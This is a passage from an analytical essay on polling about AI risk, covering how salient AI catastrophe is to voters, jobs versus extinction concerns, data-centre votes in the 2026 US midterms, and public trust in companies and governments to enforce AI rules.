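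Support for a particular policy has been less firm. The AI Policy Institute's conditional ban lost most of its support when voters could choose mandatory standards instead. People could firmly prefer less risk without having decided between a ban and standards, so the recurring majorities are better evidence of that preference than of a commitment to a pause.

A stable majority also doesn't show that the same people support a pause each time. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 34% of people hold a real opinion, all of them in favour, and the other 66% answer by tossing a coin. Two polls a year apart would both find 67% support, even though a third of the population had switched sides. Converse could detect such switching because his data covered the same people over four years. Asking the same people about a pause twice, several months apart, would show how many of today's supporters hold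 a view that could last through a political campaign.

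## How high AI risk ranks among people's concerns, and what they do about it

People can hold firm views on AI risk but rarely think about it, so how far those views affect politics depends partly on what else competes for their attention. Pollsters measure how much AI matters to people by asking them to rank issues within AI, to name any problem that comes to mind, or to say how much AI will influence their vote. Catastrophe can rank first among AI issues even though very few people mention AI when they can name any problem.

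### Three measures of salience

The 2024 edition of SARA, the Australian survey, asked people what the government should prioritise on AI, and preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes came first. Every item on the list concerned AI, so even someone who never thinks about AI could have ranked preventing catastrophe first.

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024), the open-ended survey mentioned earlier, compared AI with a wider range of dangers by asking respondents to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* tracks answers to a broader open-ended question about the most important problem facing the United States. Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults this question by telephone in July. For Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated how important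 each of 16 issues was to their vote in November.

The table includes climate change, or the nearest category, for comparison.

| Question | AI | Climate | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the government prioritise on AI? (SARA, Australia, 2024) | Preventing catastrophe came first | – | – |
| Three likeliest causes of extinction, open-ended (Elsey and Moss, Britain, 2024) | 9% | 58% | Climate change, 58% |
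| Most important problem facing the country, open-ended (Gallup, US, July 2026) | Under 0.5% (all technology) | 1% | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
| "Very important" to the midterm vote (Pew Research Center, US, autumn 2026) | 44% | 41% | The economy, 84% |

Under 0.5% of Gallup's sample is at most about half a dozen people. By autumn the technology category had reached 1%, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The result was similar in 2023, when under 1% called AI the top issue. Gallup's respondents can name more than one problem, and in July they gave about 1.3 answers each, so AI rarely came up even as an additional answer. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so someone who said that AI was taking people's jobs might be counted under unemployment, but that category was also at 1% in the autumn.

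Gallup asks about the country's problems "today", which leaves out a catastrophe that people expect in 2050. Only slightly more people name climate change than technology in response, although 41% of voters call environmental and climate policy very important to their vote. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists climate among the causes that campaigners have put on the political agenda. People may therefore care about an issue that only about 1% of them name, and it can still reach lawmakers.

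In the British survey, AI was about level with natural disasters (10%) and well behind pandemics (37%) and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes (25%). The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit, had earlier asked a similar open question, and about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI. More people choose AI when they see it on a list. In a 2023 YouGov poll of the British public, about 17% picked it, even though most respondents seem to have picked only two causes, while most of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three.

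Elsey and Moss suggest two explanations for the difference, both speculative. People may not think of AI risk on their own but find it plausible once someone mentions it, or they may think of it but leave it out because it sounds silly. If the second explanation is right, open questions understate how many people have the risk in mind.

The limit of three answers also distorts comparisons between groups. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to mention AI more than other voters. They were also much less likely to mention climate change, so many of them may have named AI only because they had an answer left.

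Naming a cause also doesn't show how likely someone thinks it is. Americans in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 15% when asked for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, yet only about 7% of Americans in the Observatory's survey named AI unprompted. Either many people hold a high estimate but seldom think about it, or they came up with one only when asked.

Some people reject the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority because they think other dangers matter more. Elsey and Moss note that respondents to Rethink Priorities' earlier American survey repeatedly called problems such as climate change and nuclear war more important. The statement places AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war and doesn't claim that AI matters more, but some respondents evidently took "priority" to mean a ranking. Someone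 who reads it that way can reject the statement and still refuse a 1% chance of catastrophe. A person who thinks AI could never cause extinction can also reject it, whatever risk they would tolerate. Disagreeing with the statement is therefore weak evidence that someone would tolerate a high risk.

Pew's 44% is far higher than Gallup's 1%, mainly because Pew let voters call as many issues very important as they liked. Adding up Pew's percentages shows that the average voter did so for about eight of the 16 issues. AI came 11th, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%). It ranked ninth among people who backed Democratic candidates, 54% of whom called it very important, and 12th among those who backed Republicans (34%).

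These voters didn't all want the same thing. Some may call AI very important because they want fewer rules so that the US can outpace China, and others because they worry about their electricity bills. Pew's question measures how much people say AI matters to them politically, and worry about catastrophe may account for only a small part of that.

### Fear for jobs and fear of catastrophe

In an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% of US voters said AI could get out of control and endanger humankind, and 84% saw it as a threat to workers. Eighty percent of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. That support might come from either fear. At least 46% of voters must have expressed both, which is about three-quarters of those who saw a danger to humankind.

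If the overall share who want stricter rules lies midway between the two parties, it would be about 70%. Since 62% saw a danger to humankind, at least 8% of voters would then want stricter rules without seeing that danger. At least as many voters fear for workers as want stricter rules, but this doesn't show that the fear drives their support. A voter may mention jobs because a pollster asked about them, and care far more about something else.

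Voters who fear only for workers or only for humankind would provide better evidence. Between 22% and 38% of voters saw a threat to workers but no danger to humankind, while at most 16% saw only the danger to humankind. If people who worry only about workers want stricter regulation as often as everyone else, most of the demand for it would probably remain if nobody feared a catastrophe. Breaking down the answers on regulation by the answers to the other two questions would settle this.

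Much of the fear for jobs concerns other people's jobs. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried in September that technology could make their own job obsolete. That was seven points more than a year earlier, but less than a third of the share of voters who saw a threat to workers in general. *How do voters feel about AI?*, a Fox News poll from November 2025, found that 58% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates within five years, while only 10% expected the opposite. But 51% of employed voters called AI good for their current job, and 39% called it bad. For their long-term careers, 43% called it good and 48% called it bad.

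Most people who want regulation to protect jobs may be thinking of their children, other workers or the country as a whole rather than themselves. The same may be true of people who refuse to accept a 1% chance of catastrophe. It is therefore hard to call concern about jobs more selfish than concern about catastrophe.

People's reasons for supporting AI regulation affect which rules would satisfy them. Suppose AI systems pass every safety test and then replace most office workers. A voter worried only about losing control of AI would be content, while one who wanted regulation to save jobs would feel that it had failed. Conversely, a law that taxed automation and paid for retraining might not lower the chance of extinction, so someone who tolerates almost no risk of catastrophe would still want more regulation.

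Pollsters could separate concern about jobs from concern about catastrophe by asking two groups whether developers should be allowed to release an AI system. One group would hear about a system that independent experts had judged safe but that would put many people out of work. The other would hear about a system that threatened no jobs but carried a 1% risk of catastrophe. Comparing the answers would show which harm people would use regulation to prevent, which the Reuters/Ipsos totals can't show.

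### Which messages move people

The concerns that move people to act can differ from those they report in polls. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* found, in the message test described earlier, that messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst. The paper argues that safety campaigners should therefore talk about everyday harms to win support for rules that would also reduce existential risk.

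The paper gives two other psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak, besides people's tendency to avoid thinking about death. People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast of AI that rapidly improves itself sounds unrealistic. They also engage less with information they can't connect to their own lives, such as warnings about a danger nobody has experienced.

Avoidance of death can't be the main obstacle, because people readily talk about other ways humanity might die out. Without prompting, 42% of respondents in the British survey named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 58% named climate change. At the Harvard event described earlier, far more people raised their estimate of the risk than lowered it, even though the talk was based on a book with a title about everyone dying. That audience chose to come, however, so people who avoid the subject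 of death may have stayed away. Most people have seen pictures of bombed cities and felt a heatwave, so the lack of any personal connection to AI risk still seems the more likely explanation for the message test result.

The paper treats nuclear war similarly. *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack, made the public pay more attention to nuclear weapons, which seems to contradict the claim that messages about mass death don't work. The paper attributes the film's effect to the fact that viewers knew the images of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions of them had lived through the Second World War. If this is right, messages about AI catastrophe might become more effective after a serious accident that people could picture. The test predates the public warnings from Anthropic employees in September 2026, so it can't show whether those warnings changed anything.

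Internet searches follow a similar pattern. According to the paper, searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the Future of Life Institute's open letter, the Center for AI Safety's statement and the international summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI regulation" were also near zero until late August 2025, when news stories about suicides linked to AI chatbots appeared. Because a search takes only a few seconds, the low volume suggests that warnings about extinction rarely led people even to look for more information, though people who had already made up their minds had no need to search.

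The paper's own survey gives another reason to doubt that fear alone decides what people do. In June 2025, about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Richer respondents were more optimistic about AI, which the paper links to wealthier people's greater trust in institutions. The paper also suggests that many people see AI as part of a broader set of changes that make life less secure. On this view, a campaign about jobs works because it builds on a complaint people already have.

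These results don't show that people tolerate a risk of catastrophe. The test compared themes with each other, so a theme could come last and still move people more than no message would. A respondent may also find a small risk of extinction completely unacceptable but feel unable to do anything about it, while they can imagine asking a school to restrict chatbots. The test is better evidence about how to organise a campaign than about how much risk its audience would accept.

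### What voters did in November 2026

In exit polls from the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters picking their most important issue from a list chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026). About nine in ten said the cost of living was a major factor in their vote, and about as many said the same of government corruption.

AI mattered in the 2026 elections mainly because of data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not the most important one. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, nationally and in every state with a closely contested Senate race. Some Democratic candidates, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Gina Hinojosa in Texas, made data centres central to their campaigns and won.

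Opponents of data centres were more likely to favour Democrats than Republicans, but this doesn't show that the issue changed their votes, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres in the first place. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an article by survey researchers, draws on an August poll of 1,000 American adults. In the poll, 76% of Democrats, 67% of independents and 52% of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Of those who opposed one, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican.

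Party loyalty could produce about half of that 23-point lead. If Democrats, Republicans and independents were equal in number, Democrats would make up 39% of opponents and Republicans 27%. If all party members then voted for their own party and independents split evenly, Democrats would lead by 12 points among opponents without data centres changing any votes.

Even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics, people who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote Democratic. But a single survey can't show whether the opposition or the voting intention came first. Voters who disliked President Donald Trump may have turned against data centres because he had strongly supported them. CBS News (2026) interpreted the exit polls as showing that the election was clearly a referendum on Trump, and that the economy was another major cause of Republican losses.

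Most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area, and most of them still voted for Republican candidates. Their views on data centres rarely outweighed the other differences between the parties. Before the election, Pew Research Center found that 44% of people who backed Republican candidates disliked leaders who support local data centres, 14% liked such leaders, and 42% didn't care either way. Among people who backed Democrats, 75% disliked such leaders.

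### Votes on data centres themselves

Ballot measures let people vote against data centres without abandoning their party. Voters approved 40 of the 41 measures that Talking Points Memo counts as limits on data centres, but this is weaker evidence of national opinion than it appears. Twenty-one of the successful measures were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban on data centres. Some measures imposed bans or moratoriums, while others only required approval for new sites or dealt with zoning. One measure, in Kansas, prohibited a type of battery storage.

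The contrast with the candidate races fits Ajzen and Fishbein's finding that attitudes best predict behaviour aimed at the same thing. Someone who opposes a data centre can vote on that view alone in a ballot measure, while a vote for Congress combines it with views on prices, immigration and the president. A referendum on pausing advanced AI might therefore do much better than a candidate who campaigned mainly for a pause. No ballot measure in November proposed a pause or anything like the ban on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill. The closest were measures on data centres.

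People may vote against a data centre for reasons other than intolerance of catastrophe. In the August poll, opponents explained their reasons in their own words, most often citing environmental damage (28%), followed by quality of life (15%), distrust of AI and the industry (13%) and higher utility bills (10%). Together, the three local or environmental reasons were mentioned about four times as often as distrust of AI. One respondent in the distrust category wanted AI "proven safe" before large-scale deployment, but the category was broad, so the share who had catastrophe in mind must be at most 13% and is probably much smaller.

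The reasons people give for opposing data centres may understate how much their views on AI matter. In the CBS News exit polls, people who thought AI did more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help society were more open to them. Noise and water use are also easier to raise at a town meeting than a general dislike of AI, and some people may cite them because they sound more respectable. A planned data centre nearby may also make people think worse of AI.

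Researchers could separate these explanations by describing the same building to everyone, with the same noise and demand for water and power. Half would read that it trains advanced AI, and half that it stores bank and hospital records. Any difference in opposition between the two groups would come from what people think of AI.

Blocking a local data centre makes little sense as a way to prevent catastrophe unless many other places do the same, because the developer can build elsewhere, and P′ then equals P. The Cato Institute mentions Google's announcement of a $15 billion data-centre expansion in Malaysia. But if the aim is to avoid noise and high bills, blocking the site works even if the company moves one county away. Local concerns are therefore a more convincing explanation for most voters, though some may have seen their vote as contributing to a wider movement. Bernie Sanders has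 cited the results in calling for a national ban.

Still, people who voted for these limits accepted a cost, which poll respondents don't have to do. CBS News found earlier in the year that more Americans thought data centres were good for local tax revenue than thought they were bad for it. Majorities opposed new data centres in urban, suburban and rural areas of the states polled. In national polls before the election, opposition ranged from 65% in the August survey to 72% in one reported by EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). Voters have shown that they will restrict part of the AI industry when they can see its effects on their surroundings, but they haven't yet had a chance to show what they would give up to reduce the risk of extinction.

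### Using AI and disliking it

Personal use of AI has risen while opinion of it has worsened. Most voters in the November exit polls thought AI did more harm than good. American polls from 2023 gave conflicting results on whether more people expected good or harm, so the size of the decline is uncertain. In Australia, Roy Morgan asked the same question each time and found that a growing majority think AI creates more problems than it solves.

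People can use AI while disapproving of it, just as people who drive to work can support a tax on petrol, so their continued use doesn't show that they are insincere about the danger. In Fox News' November 2025 poll, 50% of voters called AI a good thing in their daily lives and 37% called it good for society, so at least 13% thought it good for themselves but not for society.

One person giving up AI would also do almost nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Suppose, generously, that 500 million users together create a 3% risk and contribute equally to it. One person who stopped using AI would lower the risk by about 1 in 17 billion. They would lose all the convenience of AI for a reduction that is negligible even by the standards regulators apply to aircraft. Someone who tolerates very little catastrophic risk therefore has a reason to support rules that bind everyone, but hardly any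 reason to stop using AI themselves.

People's use of AI is some evidence of how they judge current systems. Someone who relies on a chatbot for medical questions or lets it handle their email presumably doesn't expect that product to cause a disaster. But use is weak evidence of how people judge more powerful future systems, or of what people think when they use AI because their employer requires it or their competitors use it.

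Growing use could still weaken support for restrictions by giving people more to lose, depending on what the restrictions cover. Verasight's pause and the AI Policy Institute's ban covered only more powerful systems, so someone who uses a chatbot every day could support either measure and keep the chatbot, giving up only future improvements.

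## Trust in the companies and governments that would apply the rules

A pause or a licensing rule works only if someone enforces it, and most people distrust both of the likely enforcers, AI companies and the government. Distrust of the companies should increase support for outside control, while distrust of government should make people reluctant to give it that control. Support for regulation therefore depends on which kind of distrust influences people more.

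### How few people trust either

Only 23% of Australians in the 2025 SARA survey trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. When the survey asked what stops people from using AI, 32% chose distrust of the companies making it, second to privacy concerns at 57%. Digital Watch's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026) reports that 4% of Australians in a national privacy survey said they trusted AI companies. Government agencies were among the most trusted organisations. But people answering a privacy survey were probably thinking of their personal data, not of a catastrophe.

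Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%. The question covered all businesses, so respondents might have been thinking of a bank or an employer rather than an AI developer. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) suggests one reason for distrusting AI developers. Large majorities thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI because the companies wanted to gain power and replace workers, though smaller majorities also thought the companies wanted to advance science and medicine.

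The US government does little better. In January, Fox News (2026) found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, while 36% had confidence. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports a more even split in March 2025, when 44% of adults had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI effectively and 47% had little or none. The difference more likely comes from the wording, or from comparing voters with all adults, than from a loss of trust between the two polls. Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains* had already put confidence at only 38% in June 2025.

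People can doubt a government because they think it can't control AI companies or because they think it won't. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, Americans' average trust in governments was 3.09 on a scale from 1 to 7, lower than the 3.42 for companies. But Bullock and colleagues also report an average of 4.79 for agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively. Distrust gives people a reason to demand action if they think the government could act but won't, and a reason to give up on regulation if they think it can't.

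### Neither party has the public's confidence

In the AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September 2026, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Nearly two in ten trusted both equally. According to the Los Angeles Times, only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle AI better. Among all adults, 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI.

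These totals don't show whether people who trust neither party worry more about the pace of AI. Of the 39%, anywhere from 8% to all of them could have said "too fast".

Polls can also hide this lack of trust. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans, so nearly everyone chose one. Many may have thought one party slightly less bad without trusting either.

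### Whether distrust of government leads to opposition

Distrust of government doesn't seem to turn most Australians against AI regulation. Asked to choose, 74% of Australians in the SARA survey worried more that the government wouldn't regulate AI enough, while 26% worried more about over-regulation. In the same survey, 83% thought regulation already lagged behind the technology. Noetel uses these results to challenge the Productivity Commission, an economic advisory body to the Australian government, which has argued that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort.

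The 74% don't necessarily trust their government. Expecting it to do too little is a form of distrust, but one that leads people to demand more regulation.

SARA's forced choice may even overstate the fear of over-regulation, because people who were satisfied had to pick a side. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a question with a middle option. In June and July 2026, 68% of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said it had done about the right amount, and 8% said it had done too much.

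The difference between the two American parties is also the opposite of what the prediction about government implies. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to trust the US to regulate AI effectively (36% to 54% in Pew's survey), but more likely to say the government had done too little (80% to 58% in Annenberg's). Democrats were also more likely to want the federal government, rather than the states, to take the lead (57% to 47%), even though a Republican was president. Since 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, their doubts seem to be more about the people in office than about regulation itself.

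Independents don't fit this pattern as well. They had the least confidence in the government in Fox's June 2025 poll, at 25%, but 61% told Annenberg it had done too little, close to the Republican figure. Annenberg interviewed only 157 independents, so their true figure could be about 10 points higher or lower. Democrats may also want more regulation for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a general preference for controlling big companies.

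Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), an older survey, asked the same people about company executives and a government regulator. Of 1,001 voters, 82% didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to regulate it and 14% didn't. Distrust of companies therefore doesn't always come with support for a government regulator, but it rarely comes with opposition to one. At least 26% of voters distrusted the executives without supporting an agency, and at most 17% of those who distrusted the executives opposed one.

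### Who should be in charge

Answers about who should control AI vary widely with the question. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, likely voters favored government over companies to lead on safety standards, by 62% to 24% (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). Other polls offered more options or asked about a different kind of responsibility.

| Question | Poll | Companies | Government | Other answers |
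|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should lead on safety standards? | AIPI, June 2026 | 24% | 62% | – |
| Who should oversee AI? | Fox News, December 2025 | 28% | States 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | No regulation, about 10% |
| Who should be responsible for AI safety? | Verasight, April 2026 | 43% | 28% | Independent third party, 26% |
| Who should have a great deal of responsibility? | Fox News, 2026 | 54% | Federal 51%, states 39% | – |
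| Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI? | Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Fourth place | National regulators in the top three | International and independent scientific organisations in the top three |

In Fox's December poll, the government options add up to 61%, close to the AI Policy Institute's figure, although responses were split roughly three ways between the industry, the states and Congress. Congress and the states nearly tied partly because Fox listed the president separately. When Annenberg asked Americans in early 2026 to choose between the federal government and the states, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% weren't sure.

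Verasight's finding that 43% of voters named companies as responsible for safety is compatible with low trust in companies, because "responsible" can mean having a duty as well as having authority. An airline, for example, is responsible for maintaining its planes, but the FAA decides whether they are safe to fly. Since 91% of Verasight's voters wanted at least some regulation, at least 34% of all voters, or about four in five of those who named companies, must have named companies and also wanted regulation.

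Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a later poll, taken after a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US government over a new model. Americans trusted the government twice as much to decide whether a model was safe. People can want companies to do the safety work and the government to check it without contradicting themselves.

In Fox's December poll, women and younger voters were more likely than men and older voters to want the AI industry to monitor its own creations, but they were also more likely to want a careful approach to AI. In Gallup's survey, adults under 30 trusted businesses' use of AI less than Americans overall did. Wanting the industry to monitor itself therefore seems a poor sign that someone trusts it or wants weak rules.

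In Bryson Gillette's survey, people with high or moderate scores on its test of AI knowledge put scientific bodies or regulators first, while low scorers put technology companies first. Roughly one in six adults wanted advanced AI developed through normal business or as quickly as possible, and they also tended to think the companies should decide. The question listed scientific organisations separately from governments, so respondents may have chosen them because they have expertise but no profit motive or election to win. But a scientific body can't stop a company unless a government gives it the power to do so.

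### Trust and policy support in the same people

Bullock and colleagues tested both predictions using the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey data on trust, perceived risk and policy support from the same 1,099 Americans. They used regression to estimate how policy support varies with one factor, such as trust, among people who are alike in the other factors the survey measured.

One outcome, support for slowing AI, was the average of the paired items on regulation and the item on public campaigns described earlier. The other, support for bans, was the average of three items on banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large enough to train it, and the development of sentience in AI. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

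The predictors were also averages of several answers:

- Trust in government combined a rating of governments with two questions about whether they have the power to regulate AI.
- Trust in companies combined a rating of companies with questions about whether AI's creators put safety before profits and can control what they build.
- Trust in AI covered chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing systems.
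- Perceived risk combined agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction with agreement that it may harm the respondent, people in the US and future generations.

The regressions also adjusted for age, gender, income, education, race, political orientation and exposure to AI. The table gives standardised coefficients, so a coefficient of 0.16 means that support is 0.16 standard deviations higher among people who are one standard deviation higher on the predictor. One standard deviation is about 1.6 points on each outcome scale.

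| Predictor | Slowing AI, without perceived risk | Bans, without perceived risk | Slowing AI, full model | Bans, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Variation explained | 28% | 20% | 46% | 46% |

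As predicted, support for slowing AI is higher among people who distrust companies and lower among people who distrust government. But perceived risk predicts support more strongly than either kind of trust. In the full model, support is a quarter of a point higher for each additional standard deviation of trust in government, and three-quarters of a point higher for each additional standard deviation of perceived risk.

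Yet people who trust governments are less likely, on the whole, to want AI slowed. The direct rating of trust in governments has a correlation of −0.28 with support for slowing AI, because people who trust governments also tend to trust AI companies (a correlation of 0.68) and AI itself (0.62). Bullock and colleagues repeated the regression with this single rating in place of the three-part measure. Without perceived risk, the coefficients were 0.09 for governments, −0.21 for companies and −0.38 for AI. Together they nearly reproduce the negative correlation:

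0.09 − (0.68 × 0.21) − (0.62 × 0.38) ≈ −0.29.

Distrust of government therefore slightly lowers support for regulation when everything else is equal. But people who distrust the government usually also distrust AI companies and the technology, and those doubts raise support by more than distrust of government lowers it. This would explain why large majorities want more regulation even though trust in government is low.

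In the full model, replacing the three-part measure with the single rating lowers the coefficient for slowing AI from 0.16 to 0.08. Believing that governments have the power to regulate AI may therefore matter as much as trusting them.

### Why the coefficients can't settle causes

The survey measured everything at once, so it can't show that a change in trust would change what people want. For example, the coefficient for trust in companies in the model of support for bans goes from −0.11 to about zero when the model includes perceived risk. Bullock and colleagues suggest that people who trust companies see less danger and therefore less need for a ban. But the data would also fit if people saw little danger for other reasons and trusted companies because of that. A scandal that destroyed trust in AI companies would raise support for a ban if the first explanation is right, but might not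 if the second is.

Policy views could also shape trust, since someone who wants AI regulated may come to believe that governments can regulate it. Rules can also increase trust. Nine in ten SARA respondents said that safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70% of more than 2,300 Australians said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place.

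Something the survey didn't measure, such as a general suspicion of powerful institutions, could affect all the answers, and so could acquiescence bias. Bullock and colleagues checked for such distortions and found that a single factor accounted for 37% of the variation in the main measures, below the usual warning level of 50%. They don't regard the check as conclusive.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, people preferred rules written by governments to rules written by technology firms, but aiming the rules at safety had about four times as large an effect on their preferences.

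### Wanting strict rules while doubting every regulator

Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by Trump's opposition to AI regulation. But she doubted the Democrats would do any better, and thought everyone in Washington did a poor job of acting for anyone but themselves. Her distrust may be common among people who want the strictest limits. In Bryson Gillette's survey, one in five adults trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, as did 30% of those very concerned about AI's long-term impact. People who wanted superhuman AI delayed until it was safe, or never built, were the most likely to trust nobody.

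This combination is consistent. Suppose someone thinks the risk of catastrophe is 3%, and that a well-enforced rule would cut it to 0.05%. If c is the chance that the government enforces the rule well, and a badly enforced rule does nothing, the risk under the rule is

P′ = 0.05c + 3(1 − c) percent.

With a 50% chance of good enforcement, the risk falls to about 1.5%. Even a 10% chance lowers it to 2.7%, so the person still has a reason to support the rule if it burdens them little. But someone who tolerates only a 0.1% risk would need to be more than 98% sure of good enforcement to be satisfied with the rule. Doubts about the regulator may therefore lead them to ask for a stricter law rather than oppose the proposed one.

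Distrust of the government is a stronger reason to oppose regulation when people expect officials to abuse their power, for example by favouring companies with political connections. People might also oppose a rule if they expect it to be ineffective and have high costs. The polls rarely separate these fears from the simpler worry that the government won't do enough.

Distrust doesn't seem to have prevented majority support for the Sanders–Casar bill. In the September 2026 poll, 68% of voters supported it, although only 36% of voters in Fox's January poll were confident in federal regulation. If both polls describe the same population, at least half of the voters without that confidence must have supported the bill, even if every confident voter did.

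The bill could still lose some of that support in a campaign. The Data for Progress question was about the pause and the ban, while an opponent could ask voters whether they want this administration deciding when the pause ends. Voters who think the government is too close to the industry might expect weak rules and an early end to the pause. They could stop supporting the bill or demand that Congress write the safety conditions into the law.

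In principle, distrust should reduce support for licensing more than support for a ban, because a licensing authority has to judge every new system, while a ban leaves officials less discretion. The evidence for this is thin. Trust in government has a slightly smaller coefficient for bans than for slowing AI, but the difference could be chance, and none of the survey questions about bans specified who would enforce the ban.

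Some voters would rather have states regulate AI too than rely on Washington alone. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes federal rules, another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and only 16% would bar states from regulating it. Voters also preferred requiring government review of the most capable models to letting companies choose whether to take part, by 65% to 22%. The accord that major AI companies signed with the White House in autumn 2026 calls for internal and external reviews, but it is voluntary.

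The greater difficulty may be finding politicians to push a bill through. Four in ten adults trust neither party on AI, so a party that passed strict rules couldn't count on much credit. Voters who doubt that anyone will enforce the rules may also see little reason to reward the politicians who wrote them.
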